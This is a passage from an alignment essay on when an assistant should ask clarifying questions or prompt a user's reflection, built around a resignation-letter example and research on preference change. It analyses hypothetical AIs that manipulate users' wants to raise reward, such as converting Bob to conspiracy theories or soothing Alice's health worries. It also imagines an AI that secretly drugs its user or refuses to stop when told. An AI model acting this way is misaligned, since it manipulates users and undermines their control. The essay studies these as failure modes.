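*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) adapts the game to conversations with language models. Its system, REVOIR, keeps a weighted list of guesses about what the user means. It drafts several questions, simulates how the user would reply if each guess were right, and estimates how good its next action would be after the reply. REVOIR asks only if this estimate, minus a penalty for the exchange, is higher than the value of acting at once.

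Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on simulated cooking tasks in which users had hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. When it had examples of users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the hidden preferences. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about six percentage points better than an assistant that always asked.

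In a separate test on ambiguous questions, two methods that ask clarifying questions to reduce uncertainty produced answers about as good as REVOIR's. With one of the models tested, however, they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR did. Ordinary reasoning models tended to ask fewer questions at higher reasoning effort, so better reasoning does not automatically include reasoning about whether to ask.

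REVOIR also asked fewer questions when users could correct its answer afterwards. An assistant would likewise have less reason to ask before sending the resignation letter if the user could withdraw it unread in the morning. Sending would then give +10 to users who stand by the letter and about 0 to those who withdraw it, which is as good as getting a perfect answer to the assistant's question before sending.

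M R and colleagues removed known details from long image descriptions and rewarded a small language model for recovering them by questioning a simulated user. Then 76 participants used the trained and untrained versions of the model to recreate pictures. They answered an average of 2.8 questions per picture with the trained version, compared with 4.9 with the untrained one, and the results were closer to the originals. The questions and answers were longer, but the rounds took less time.

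Some evaluations reward asking without weighing whether each question is worth the interruption. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which tests how well AI assistants support human agency, gives models requests that lack crucial information and treats a clarifying question as generally the supportive response. A model loses 4 of 10 points if its questions miss the most critical missing information. This scoring will often favor the same response as a value-of-information test, since crucial information tends to be worth asking for. They differ when a user would prefer a quick guess that they can correct.

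All of these results concern clarifying questions. In the original assistance game, the human knows θ from the start, and θ never changes. REVOIR's simulated users also answer from an intention they already have. The participants recreating pictures could look at the original whenever they liked, but the user with the resignation letter has no comparable reference for what they want. M R and colleagues acknowledge that people who delegate a task may have uncertain or evolving preferences.

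### When the user does not know the answer

Suppose the assistant asks, "Are you sure you want to send this tonight?" Users who will regret the letter may feel just as sure at midnight as those who won't. If everyone replies "I'm sure", the assistant learns nothing. The chance that the user will stand by the letter is still 0.9 and the expected result of sending it is still 3, so the question has no value even if asking it has no downside.

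An assistant that assumes the user already knows what they want would get this case wrong. It would expect a perfect answer worth 6, ask the question, hear "I'm sure" and send the letter with complete confidence. It would have done better to send the letter without asking, despite its doubts, since the result would have been the same and the user wouldn't have had to answer a question.

The assistant might do better to prompt reflection by asking whether the user wants to leave the job or to get away from something that happened today. Suppose the question leads half of the users who would regret sending the letter to realize it and wait, and has no effect on anyone else. Out of 100 users, 90 send the letter and are glad, 5 wait, and 5 send it and regret it. The expected result is 0.9 × 10 + 0.05 × 0 − 0.05 × 60 = 6, so the prompt adds 3. If stopping to think lowers the user's result by 1,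 the prompt still adds 2. A faithful assistant then has the same reason to prompt reflection as to ask about apples and oranges, which is that it expects to serve the user better afterwards.

However, the prompt may also dissuade people who had good reasons to resign. Suppose it talks a fifth of the settled users out of sending the letter, or 18 users in every 100. Each of them ends up with −5 instead of +10, a loss of 15. This lowers the prompt's value by 0.18 × 15 = 2.7, leaving only 0.3. The prompt does more harm than good if it dissuades more than about 22% of settled users. The margin is smaller for the user who has planned for three months. If the probability that this user is settled is 0.99, the prompt is worth at most 0.3, and dissuading about 2% of such users would cancel that.

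The assistant also can't tell who has changed their mind for good reasons. In the example where the prompt changes the minds of a fifth of settled users, 23 users in every 100 decide to wait, and 18 of those would have stood by the letter. A developer who measured success by how many people reconsidered would count this prompt as a success, even though it misled most of those people. Trials of help with thinking could measure how often real prompts help or unsettle people.

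Supplying a fact can be a safer way to get much of the benefit. Suppose that 10 in every 100 users would regret the letter, 4 of them because of the lost bonus. Mentioning the bonus is then worth 0.04 × 60 = 2.4. The mention takes a few seconds to read and is unlikely to unsettle people who already know about the bonus or don't care about it. The assistant might mention the bonus first and prompt further thought only if the user's reply gives it a reason to.

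These calculations are only as good as the assistant's model of the user. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) reports an exchange between Stuart Russell, a co-author of the original assistance game, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky argued that an AI in such a game stops gathering evidence when gathering more is no longer worthwhile, even if it is still uncertain. If its method of learning people's preferences is flawed, he argued, it will then act on mistaken beliefs about what they want. Russell replied that this error could occur only if the AI had assigned the truth zero probability from the start.

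An ordinary assistant could have a similar problem. If it assigns zero probability to users being unsure of what they want, nothing they say will raise that probability, and it will always judge prompts to reflect worthless. Russell's reply suggests that designers can avoid this by including that possibility from the start.

### Good's theorem

The user can also ask whether it is worth finding out more before deciding. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that, for someone who maximizes expected utility, making a free observation before choosing never lowers their expected utility, and raises it if some possible result would change their choice. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof and traces the idea to Frank Ramsey and Janina Hosiasson, decades earlier.

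The proof compares two ways of choosing. Let f(j, k) be the utility of act j in the cases where the observation has result k, multiplied by the probability of those cases. Someone who chooses now has to pick a single act for all results, and the best they can get is the largest total for any one act. Someone who observes first can pick the best act for each result separately. The second way can't be worse, because they could always pick the same act every time. In symbols:

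Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

Sending the resignation letter adds 9 to the expected value from the cases where the user stands by it and −6 from the cases where they regret it. Holding it adds −4.5 and 0. A user who decides now does best by sending it, for an expected value of 9 − 6 = 3. A user who first learns which case is true sends it only if they would stand by it, which raises the expected value to 9 + 0 = 9. The theorem concerns expectations, so a person may still be unlucky and learn something misleading.

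The observation can be the result of the person's own thinking. In *The Value of Knowledge*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms extended the theorem to a person who gains no outside evidence and is "just going to think about some subject matter", provided they meet a requirement he called condition M. Suppose half an hour's thought might leave a user 40% confident that they would stand by the letter. Condition M requires that their probability now of standing by it, given that they will end up at 40%, is also 40%. This means they trust their thinking to lead them where the evidence points.

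Good's theorem therefore gives a user who is unsure what they want a reason to reflect that doesn't depend on anyone else's view of how they should live. If thinking takes no time or effort and they trust it, it can't make their decision worse in expectation. An assistant that serves this user has a reason to offer them a chance to reflect. But several of the theorem's conditions can fail in a conversation at midnight.

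### Where the conditions fail

Good's theorem guarantees that thinking is worthwhile only if the observation is free, and Ahmed and Salow note in *Don't Look Now* that this rules out any loss of money, time or opportunity. A user who thinks at midnight loses at least some sleep, and in the example, a settled user who thinks until morning ends up with −5 instead of +10. The user therefore has to compare the benefit of thinking with what they lose by it. Skyrms pointed out that if deliberation may never produce a decision, the person must also count the expected loss from not deciding. A user who has been thinking about resigning for ten years may already have suffered that loss.

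Good's theorem also requires that the person be able to ignore what they learn. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) includes a proof that free information can have negative value for a decision maker who has to act on it. An assistant that prompts reflection is in this position. Suppose 30% of settled users decide against sending the letter because of its question. If the assistant could disregard their hesitation and send every letter, it would still get the original 3. But a faithful assistant can't send a letter that the user has asked it to hold. Good's theorem therefore doesn't rule out harm to the user from a badly judged prompt, even if the prompt takes no time.

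Good's theorem also assumes that the person will respond well to what they learn. This is condition M, which Skyrms described as a requirement that deliberation be unbiased. His example of someone who violates it is Ulysses, who expects the sirens' song to make him stop believing the rocks are dangerous. Ulysses sensibly arranges not to hear the song or, failing that, not to be able to act on it. A user may similarly know that they can talk themselves into anything late at night. An assistant that steers the user creates the same problem, because a conversation is biased if the assistant has picked its conclusion beforehand. A user who suspects this has good reason not to have the conversation, even if it would take no time or effort.

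Introspection may also be too imprecise. Ahmed and Salow describe an unmarked clock with a hand that can point to any of 60 positions. From a glance, you can tell only that the hand is at its true position or one of the two next to it. Suppose you may bet on whether the position's number is odd or even. If it is odd, two of the three positions you can't rule out are even, so you bet on even and lose. You lose for the same reason if it is even. Ahmed and Salow admit that philosophers disagree about what you can learn from such a glance. If Ahmed and Salow are right, introspection could mislead a user in the same way when a decision depends on a distinction too fine for them to detect, such as whether they are tired of the job or tired of this month's project.

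Users may also lack the precise desires that Good's theorem requires. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem does not extend to people with imprecise beliefs or desires, given the plausible theories of how such people should decide. A user who can't say even roughly how much they would miss their colleagues may have imprecise desires.

Finally, learning must not change how good the available acts are. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and is sure it is dry because he has lit it to check. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a reader is choosing between a crime novel and a biography. A summary of the novel's plot would tell them more about it but spoil the suspense they wanted to read it for. One possible reply is that the summary was never free, because reading it meant losing the suspense. This saves the theorem,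 but the reader still has to decide whether the information is worth that loss.

Reflection can similarly change how much a user enjoys their job. Someone who spends an evening listing everything wrong with it may enjoy it less if they stay, so the decision no longer has the payoffs they set out to estimate. The thinking is even harder to value if it changes what the user wants. Suppose the user wanted to leave before the evening's reflection, but afterwards wants to stay and compete for the manager's position. Their new choice is worse by their original wants but better by their new ones. Good's theorem can't settle which wants should count, because it assumes that the user's utilities stay the same. The value-of-information formula relies on the same assumption, so an assistant can't use it to evaluate thinking that creates a want instead of discovering one.

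## When the user has no settled want to discover

Someone deciding whether to leave a job may not yet have a settled want, meaning one they would keep after thinking about it. The questions they answer may then help determine which want they form.

### How questions can create preferences

Psychologists have found that people often construct a preference while answering a question about it, instead of reporting one they already had. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), reviewed two decades of this research. For one experiment, Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein went to the floor of a Las Vegas casino and offered people pairs of bets, played with chips worth 25 cents each. A typical pair was:

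- a safer bet, with an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24;
- a riskier bet, with a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5.

Both bets are worth 9 chips on average. When participants chose which one to play, they split about evenly. Later they named the lowest price they would accept for each bet, and about 88% of the time they asked more for the riskier one. Even among people who had chosen the safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the riskier one.

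Slovic attributes the reversals to people focusing on the sums of money when they set a price but giving more weight to the chance of winning when they choose. When experimenters replaced cash with prizes such as a dinner for two, the rate of reversals fell from 41% to 24%. The effect also appears outside gambling. In a choice between two road-safety programs, 67% of respondents chose the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other respondents filled in a missing figure to make the programs equally attractive, and their answers implied that only 4% of them would have chosen that program.

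Some economists ran experiments meant to discredit these findings and got the same reversals. Others eventually eliminated them in market experiments with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. People can therefore learn to be consistent through practice that someone deciding whether to resign doesn't get.

Constructed preferences may also fade quickly. In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008) asked students to imagine choosing between two jobs, one with better pay and more vacation, the other with a shorter commute and a private office. The students rated these features before, during and after the choice. By the time they decided, their ratings had shifted to favor the job they chose. In an experiment with 28 students, the shift had disappeared a week later. In another with 82 students, it disappeared within 15 minutes in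 three of the four groups.

These shifts strengthened the students' existing preferences rather than reversing them. But the students had no real job at stake, and Simon and colleagues expected some changes to last longer when a decision is unfamiliar or people keep returning to it. An assistant therefore shouldn't assume that a want which appears during a conversation will last. Even a want that lasts only 15 minutes could lead a user to send a resignation letter.

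### Choices that change the person

Some choices change what a person wants in ways they cannot foresee by thinking beforehand. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls the experiences these choices lead to "transformative", and *Epistemically Transformative Experience* (Friedman, 2015) quotes Paul's definitions of two kinds. An epistemically transformative experience teaches someone something they could not have learned without having it. A personally transformative experience substantially changes someone's point of view, including their core preferences or how they experience being themselves.

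According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, Paul's main example is parenthood, because nobody can anticipate what becoming a parent will be like. In *The Transformative Experience*, Paul also imagines being invited to become a vampire. People who have become vampires say it is fabulous, but that a human can't understand what it is like. Their enthusiasm is hard to use as evidence, since becoming a vampire may have changed what they enjoy.

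Sebo and Paul (2021) conclude in *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience* that choices that change what a person cares about limit people's ability to make informed, rational and authentic plans. An assistant could tell a user considering having a child what childcare costs, but not what they will care about as a parent, and the user could not find that out by reflecting harder.

Asking whether the user will be glad afterwards may not help either. Paul and Sunstein (2025) argue in *As Judged by Themselves* that the standard of making people better off by their own judgment gives no unique answer for transformative choices, because people might be happy either way. They allow that a comparison of welfare might settle the matter, despite serious doubts about whether the outcomes can be compared. An assistant that relied on such a comparison would be serving the user's interests, which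 Gabriel lists separately from their preferences.

Paul suggests considering whether one values discovering what the new life would be like, and becoming a different person, more than staying as one is. The user may be able to answer that now, so an assistant could ask this question without predicting what the user will want later.

### Two honest assistants

Suppose the user with the resignation letter waits until morning, is no longer angry, and still doesn't know whether to leave. They know about the bonus and every other relevant fact. Suppose also that there are two versions of this morning, identical except that the user talks to a different assistant in each. Both assistants are honest, and neither favors staying or leaving.

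One assistant asks, "What would you miss most if you left?" The user thinks of the trainees they have taught, realizes how much this matters to them, and stays. The other asks, "If you didn't already work there, would you apply for this job today?" The user decides they wouldn't, realizes how much they want to do something new, and resigns. A year later, each version of the user is content with the decision, and considering the other question has not changed their mind.

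Even a brief shift in what a user wants can lead to either of two opposite, lasting wants, if it tips a choice that changes the person. The findings of Simon and colleagues suggest that a question's effect could fade within the hour, but the user acts during that hour. A user who leaves spends a year among new colleagues, while one who stays trains another group of beginners, and each comes to care more about the life they are living.

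It is unclear what "doing what the user wants" refers to that morning. The user may have had a hidden want all along, in which case one of the two versions is mistaken. That want might be identified by the answer the user would give after hearing both questions. But that answer could depend on which question came first, and the two versions have now heard both and still disagree.

Another possibility is that either answer counts as what the user wants. An assistant would then have no reason to prefer one of the two questions, though it could still fail, for example by leading the user to a decision that neither version would accept.

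A third description is that the user had no want about leaving that morning, only related wants, such as to know the facts, to decide without pressure and to avoid a choice they would regret. Both assistants served those wants. This description seems the most accurate, and on it Christiano's definition settles little, because an assistant can aim de dicto at "whatever the user wants", but that phrase picks out no particular decision until the user has thought.

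The idealized want is no clearer, because two good ways of thinking led this user to opposite answers. An assistant that could perfectly predict the user's thoughts would still learn only that the user will stay if it asks one question and leave if it asks the other.

### Rewards that change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) studies this difficulty mathematically. It adds a "cognitive state" θ to a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an AI repeatedly observes the state of the world, acts, and receives a reward. θ covers anything about the person that affects how they evaluate events, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can change θ as well as the world, whereas in an assistance game θ never changes.

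Carroll and colleagues give the example of an AI that can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. In his natural state, Bob doesn't want to see them, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist. As a conspiracy theorist, he would want the AI to always show them to him, even if he later stopped believing them. No policy is best by both sets of wants, and they call such a situation "normatively ambiguous".

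To say what the AI should do, its designers have to decide which version of Bob evaluates each step. Let R(θ; t) be the reward that someone in state θ would assign to what happens at step t. Three obvious objectives, over steps 0 to H − 1, are then:

- real-time reward: Σₜ R(θₜ; t), where Bob judges each step as he is at the time;
- initial reward: Σₜ R(θ₀; t), where Bob as he was at the start judges everything;
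- final reward: Σₜ R(θ_H; t), where Bob as he is at the end judges everything.

Under real-time reward, showing Bob the first conspiracy theory scores −100, because he still dislikes it. Each one after that scores +100. The total is 0 after two steps and +100 after three, so an AI that plans at least three steps ahead does best by converting him. Carroll and colleagues proved a more general result for simple cases with two possible sets of wants and a one-way change between them. If the changed person would give higher rewards on average in the long run, an AI that maximizes real-time reward and plans far enough ahead will always cause the change.

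Initial reward is less safe than it looks. The AI gains nothing from Bob's later approval, but if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist at the start, it will keep him one and win him back if he begins to doubt. It can also change people to satisfy their old wants. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would dislike the life. An AI serving his initial wants pushes him into poetry and keeps him there even though he is unhappy.

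Carroll and colleagues compared eight notions of alignment and found a fault in each. They measured an AI's influence on a person's wants against how those wants would have developed if the AI had done nothing.

| Notion of alignment | Whose evaluation counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user at each moment | The AI gains by making the user easier to please |
| Final reward | The user at the end | Any influence that wins the user's eventual approval scores well |
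| Initial reward | The user at the start | The AI locks in early wants, or changes the user to satisfy them |
| Natural shifts reward | The user as they would have developed without the AI | The AI can't help them develop better wants, and may still influence them badly |
| Constrained real-time reward | The user at each moment, if the AI leaves the development of their wants unchanged | Doing nothing is often the only option left |
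| Myopic reward | The user at the next step only | Clickbait can still pay off, and the AI can't plan ahead |
| Privileged reward | One version that the designers consider correct | Someone has to choose that version, and the AI may still push the user away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every version the user could become | Doing nothing is often the only option left |

ParetoUD stands for Pareto efficiency and "unambiguous desirability". The AI may follow a policy only if every version of the person that could come about rates it at least as highly as inaction. Among those policies, it picks one that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another. This permits influence that all versions welcome, perhaps including some kinds of teaching, but Bob's two versions agree on so little that the AI does nothing.

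The same faults arise with the two assistants. Final reward is high for both questions, because each version of the user ends up content. Real-time reward favors whichever question produces the more easily satisfied user, which is a bad reason to ask it. ParetoUD would probably forbid both questions, leaving an undecided user without help, because the version who values the trainees would rather the assistant had said nothing than prompted a resignation.

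The examples are deliberately simple, so they show that each notion can fail but not how often it would. A deeper problem, Carroll and colleagues point out, is that retelling Bob's story with the same numbers can make the influence look desirable, for instance if he dislikes his first piano lesson but loves all the later ones. The mathematics is the same in both stories, so designers can't use it to determine whether the influence is legitimate. Still, Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people generally manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of how to serve someone whose wants change.

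### Judging from where the user ends up

*Constructive Alignment* accepts that an AI will influence what people want, and proposes limits on how. The AI tries to improve the person's well-being, as best it can estimate it, subject to five constraints on the whole course of the interaction:

- Inner coherence limits conflict between the person's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values.
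- Reflective endorsement requires that the person, judging by their preferences at the end, would not much prefer a readily available alternative course.
- Bounded influence limits how far and how fast the AI moves the person's preferences, compared with a baseline.
- Epistemic integrity requires that the factual errors behind the person's preferences are not expected to grow.
- Empowerment under uncertainty favors keeping the person's options open when the AI is unsure what they want.

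Reflective endorsement uses the same standpoint as final reward, so on its own it would have the same fault. Carroll and colleagues describe a user, Alice, who asks her assistant to keep her away from unhealthy food. The assistant learns that soothing her worries about her health makes her more satisfied than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up content, so she endorses what happened. The other constraints could rule this out. The soothing violates epistemic integrity if it makes Alice's beliefs about her health less accurate, and it exceeds the limit on influence if it moves her wants far enough from the baseline.

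The constraints are less useful for choosing between the two honest assistants. Both versions of the user endorse the outcome, have accurate beliefs, and have goals that fit their values. To apply the limit on influence, we can score wanting to stay as −1, being undecided as 0, and wanting to leave as +1. The baseline is an assistant that says nothing and leaves the user at 0. Each question moves the user by 1, so any limit allows both questions or neither.

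The proposed measure also misses some influence, because it compares the user's average preferences under the AI's policy with their average under the baseline. An assistant that picked one of the two questions by tossing a coin would leave the average at 0, so it would count as having no influence, even though its question always moves the user by 1. Measuring how far the user moves in each possible conversation would capture this influence, but both questions would still score the same.

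Empowerment under uncertainty gives the most practical advice here. An assistant that doesn't know what the user wants could suggest a month's leave before resigning, so that the user can still either stay or resign. This delays the choice but doesn't identify which question should guide it.

Whether an AI answer seems to have served the user also depends on when the user judges it. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to rate AI answers immediately and again after related events in their lives. When people revised their ratings of trust, they mostly lowered them. *Constructive Alignment* acknowledges that what a person endorses depends on the moment chosen, and that alignment is not fully determined until someone decides which changes in a person count as improvements.

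### When helping someone think also shapes them

If a user has no settled want, an assistant has nothing to infer, and the user's own thinking may be the only way to form a want the assistant can serve. The assistant therefore has a stronger reason to help the user reflect than it does when a want is hidden, because it might infer a hidden want without prompting any thought.

For the same reason, helping a user reflect also influences them. The assistants in the example did not steer the user, because neither had chosen a conclusion for them. But if an assistant could predict where each question would lead, choosing a question would amount to choosing the answer. A more capable assistant would therefore find it harder to be neutral. Staying silent wouldn't make it neutral either, since it might also be able to predict that the user, left alone, would follow the next day's mood or a friend's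 advice.

Existing systems already help users reflect while learning what they want. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, a language model guesses which features matter to the user and suggests others to consider, and the user can revise their view until they call it stable. In studies with 30 participants, on questions such as whether a character in a farming game behaved respectfully, the system predicted people's judgments 9–12% more accurately than a version without the reflective dialogue. Because participants made those judgments after the dialogue, the improvement could mean that the system learned their standards, that the dialogue shaped those standards, or both.

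Slovic compares eliciting someone's values to the work of an architect, who builds a defensible expression of them, rather than that of an archaeologist, who uncovers them. Slovic and colleagues had recommended that surveys about the environment work through the dimensions of a person's values systematically before combining them. An assistant could similarly ask both questions about the job and explain that each brings out different considerations. The result would then depend less on one question, though the assistant would still have to choose which considerations to raise and in what order.

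*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes that a general assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant instead of aligning with a person, because it is unclear what such alignment means once the person's preferences change. Both assistants might meet those standards. This avoids the need to find a want that doesn't exist, but it replaces "what the user wants" with norms for the role, which people would have to agree on.

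### Preferences about how preferences change

Christiano's approach can still aim at what the user wants, because people also have preferences about how their preferences change. The AI in *Corrigibility* helps users clarify their preferences because they want that help, and for the same reason it can respect their wishes about what may change their minds. A user with no view on whether to resign may still firmly want not to be flattered or frightened into one. They may want to hear objections, or to take a week over any large decision. An assistant can serve these existing wants while the user is still undecided.

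This answer handles manipulation well. Bob in his natural state doesn't want to become a conspiracy theorist, and an assistant that respects this won't turn him into one, even if he would later enjoy being one. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can express preferences like Bob's only indirectly. They suggest that letting reward functions evaluate the change from one set of wants to another might better capture legitimate influence and personal autonomy.

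But preferences about change can also change. Once Bob is a conspiracy theorist, he wants the AI to keep showing him the theories even if he loses interest, so his earlier and later selves disagree about this as well. A user may also form a view about being challenged only when the assistant asks, "Do you want me to push back on this?", and the wording could affect the answer. Christiano has said that ideas such as staying in control or becoming better informed should be understood as the user would understand them on reflection, not as the user understands them now. That corrects shallow judgments, but it assumes that reflection has one result, and the case of the two assistants casts doubt on that.

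The answer is even more limited for transformative choices, because people can't fully say which changes they would welcome before they know what those changes are like. Most people's preferences about how they change rule out lies, pressure and flattery, which may be most of what users need protection from. But these preferences are too general to settle whether the assistant should ask about the trainees or about applying for the job again, since both are honest questions.

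## The argument that faithful service already includes help with reflection

An assistant that is trying to do what its user wants may have to help the user think, even if it places no value on reflection itself. The argument for this has five premises:

1. An aligned assistant serves wants about which the user can be mistaken.
2. The assistant often has reason to suspect such a mistake.
3. Often only the user's own thinking can correct it.
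4. Reflection tends to correct it.
5. The user wants it corrected, even at the cost of stopping to think.

The conclusion is that when all five hold, an aligned assistant will try to help the user reflect. Because intent alignment concerns motive, this depends on whether the assistant believes that they hold.

This argument is a reconstruction; several writers hold one or two of its premises but do not put it in this form. Christiano accepts premise 1, because by "want" he means an idealization that the user can get wrong. Dai comes closest to premise 2. Dai warned AI designers not to assume that people are safe, because many of the failures that worry AI safety researchers probably have counterparts in human minds. Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, supports premise 3. Herd thinks a good AI will ask instead of guessing when a user is confused about an important want, and will suggest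 that the user spend some time working it out. Dai also supports premise 4, having counted moral and philosophical reflection among people's built-in safety mechanisms. Christiano relied on something like premise 5 in *Corrigibility*, where the AI helps users clarify their preferences because they would like that help.

### Following instructions instead of serving wants

The argument doesn't apply to an assistant whose goal is to follow users' instructions rather than serve their wants. In *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, Seth Herd (2024) recommends this goal, which he also calls "do what I mean and check", for the first AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human-level abilities). The AI would learn what people mean by what they say, without trying to learn what they want.

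Herd uses a good employee as the model for how an AI should follow instructions. When asked to prepare some reports for the first time, this employee repeats back which reports they will prepare, where they will get the information and when they will finish. When asked to increase sales of one product, they avoid taking customers from the company's other products, because the boss might not want that. Herd prefers the goal of following instructions partly because nobody knows how to specify human values precisely enough for an AI to act on them alone. An AI that follows instructions will also stop when told to, which lets people correct it as they go.

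The instruction to send the resignation letter is clear, so an AI of this kind might confirm the manager's address and send it. Herd does advise telling the AI to check before doing anything consequential, but that means somebody has to request help with reflection. A user could add a standing instruction such as "Before you send anything I can't take back, tell me what I may have missed", and the AI would then mention the bonus. If the instruction were "Make me think twice when I write to my manager at night", the AI would prompt the user to reflect.

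Herd acknowledges a drawback of this design in *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025). The AI's target is what a particular person says they want right now, and those instructions may be foolish or accidentally catastrophic. Herd expects developers to choose this target anyway, because it is close to how they already train models and leaves them in control.

Whether an AI can stop at following instructions is disputed. *intent alignment seems incoherent* (2025) argues that every instruction in ordinary language leaves open how much to do, how far to go and what trade-offs to accept. An AI that asks for clarification gets answers with new ambiguities, so it eventually has to use its own judgment. To judge well in extreme cases, it has to distinguish what people want in the moment from what they would endorse on reflection. The post concludes that following people's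 intent either turns into serving their "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what they would want if they knew more and had thought longer, or breaks down.

Herd agreed that following long-term intent is incoherent, because people don't have many long-term intentions. By "intent alignment" Herd means following a person's short-term intent, which seems coherent. This reply works for most requests. To send the letter as the user meant it, the assistant has to know whether they would want the blank last working day filled in, but it doesn't have to know what they would think of their career after a year of reflection. The post is right, though, that there is no sharp line between interpreting an instruction and correcting it. An employee who knew about the bonus and said nothing would be a poor interpreter of "send my resignation". Interpretation therefore involves some mild idealization,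 which may call for a sentence about the bonus but not a discussion of the user's motives.

### Keeping the user able to correct the AI

In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) propose that an AI's overriding goal should instead be to empower particular people to guide, correct and control it. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, distinguishes this from satisfying those people's preferences. Suppose an AI has one chance to take an action and can't ask its user first. The action has a 60% chance of a result worth 100 to the user and a 40% chance of an irreversible mistake worth −100. The expected value is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20, so an AI that serves preferences might go ahead. Harms's AI would do nothing unless the user had already ordered the action and confirmed that they understood the risk.

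Harms explains the design through stories about an AI called Cora and her user, Prince. In one, Prince sends Cora to buy bread. At the store she overhears that he can't tolerate gluten, but she can't reach him to check. She buys ordinary bread anyway, because that is the straightforward way to follow the order and the store accepts returns. Harms lists this rigidity among the design's drawbacks. Cora is rigid in this way because her job isn't to satisfy Prince's preferences.

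In a discussion with Herd, Harms used an example to argue that serving wants is dangerous. On Monday, Max wants his Tuesday self to want to exercise, but he is wary of being modified and doesn't trust an AI to rearrange his neurons to make that happen. Harms thinks the AI should set Max's preferences aside and follow his instructions, even if his distrust is unjustified. An AI that tried to do what Max wants might manipulate him into wanting to exercise, since that is his underlying wish.

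This is a real difficulty for premise 1. If an assistant serves wants that the user can be mistaken about, it can treat Max's distrust as a mistake, for example because he has misunderstood the procedure. But under the five-premise argument, the assistant would explain the procedure and ask what worries him about it, which is milder than changing his brain. He might discover that he minds the risk, or that he minds someone else changing him, however safe the procedure is. Herd similarly answered that Max both wants and doesn't want to be influenced, so the AI should ask him when and how he would accept influence, and suggest that he take time to think.

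Harms replied that the AI need not share Max's confusion. If it could read his innermost desires, it might be sure of the answer. If it were also confident that it knew better than he did, it would have no reason to stop when he told it to.

Harms's own design includes some help with thinking, but for a different reason. Prince likes to get drunk on Friday nights, which Cora considers bad because he is less able to correct her when drunk or sick. She could secretly give him a drug that removes the craving, and she suspects he would later be glad. Instead, she suggests that he stop drinking and offers him the drug openly. She accepts his refusal. In another story, Prince grows inactive and unhappy because Cora does all his physical work, and she doesn't mention it until the problems have begun to show.

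The difference also affects what an AI notices. Harms, who also posts as Raelifin, describes an agent that is sent for groceries and has attention to spare on the way. Harms finds it unclear what "do what I mean" requires the agent to think about. Cora would look for flaws in herself and for facts Prince needs to correct her. An agent devoted to Prince's wants might wonder whether he has overlooked something in his own life, and would be more likely to read his employment contract before sending his resignation. Premise 2, that the assistant often has reason to suspect a mistake, therefore depends partly on what the assistant looks for.

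Cora would probably make sure that Prince knew the letter was hard to take back, and then send it. She would have no reason to ask whether he wanted to leave the job or just escape a bad day, unless the answer affected his control over her. So developers can design a cautious and useful assistant to which the argument doesn't apply. Premise 1 could still be true of assistants that serve wants in Christiano's idealized sense, but whether it is true of a particular assistant depends on which kind its developers choose to build.

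### Predicting what the user would conclude

The mind-reading machine points to a more general objection that applies even to assistants that do serve wants. A capable assistant could predict what the user would conclude on reflection and act on that without the user having to reflect. Premise 3, that often only the user's own thinking can correct the mistake, would become false as assistants improve.

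*LLMs as amplifiers, not assistants* proposes a way of building AI that could be used like this: training large language models to predict what users would have produced themselves with more time, energy or resources. If a user asks for an essay on the Civil War, the model predicts what they would write after several hours of research. If they ask for a table at a Thai restaurant they will love, it predicts which restaurant they would pick if they chose very deliberately. The expected benefit is safety, because what a user would do with a few more hours is fairly definite, and users wouldn't scheme against themselves.

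The proposal comes with a warning that predictions become less reliable as the imagined effort grows. A user might actually spend a few hours on a short story, so the model's prediction has a correct answer. It is much less clear what would happen if someone spent a year writing the perfect email to their manager, one of the proposal's examples. If the imagined user can also hire people, the model has to predict what those people would do, including any who might deceive the user.

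Suppose an angry user asks an assistant for help with a resignation letter. If the assistant predicts what the user would write after another hour of work, the result will probably be a better-worded letter from someone who is still angry. To predict what the user will think of the job once the anger has passed, it has to look ahead at least a night, and perhaps through weeks of ordinary working days. Predictions that could replace the user's reflection are therefore harder to make than predictions that improve a draft.

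Amplifying a plan is also different from revising it. The proposal describes an amplifier as a function that takes the current state and the user's volition and returns a new state. At midnight the user's volition is to resign, so an amplifier would help the user resign effectively. To bypass reflection, the amplifier would have to predict how the user's volition would change.

The author tried the proposed method on the post itself. Given past writing and a rough outline, Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, predicted the finished text. This saved time, but the author still had to edit heavily, combine several predictions and write some parts from scratch. The author knew what they were trying to say, so they could correct the drafts. A user who doesn't know whether they want to leave their job can't check a prediction about that without doing the thinking the prediction was supposed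 to replace.

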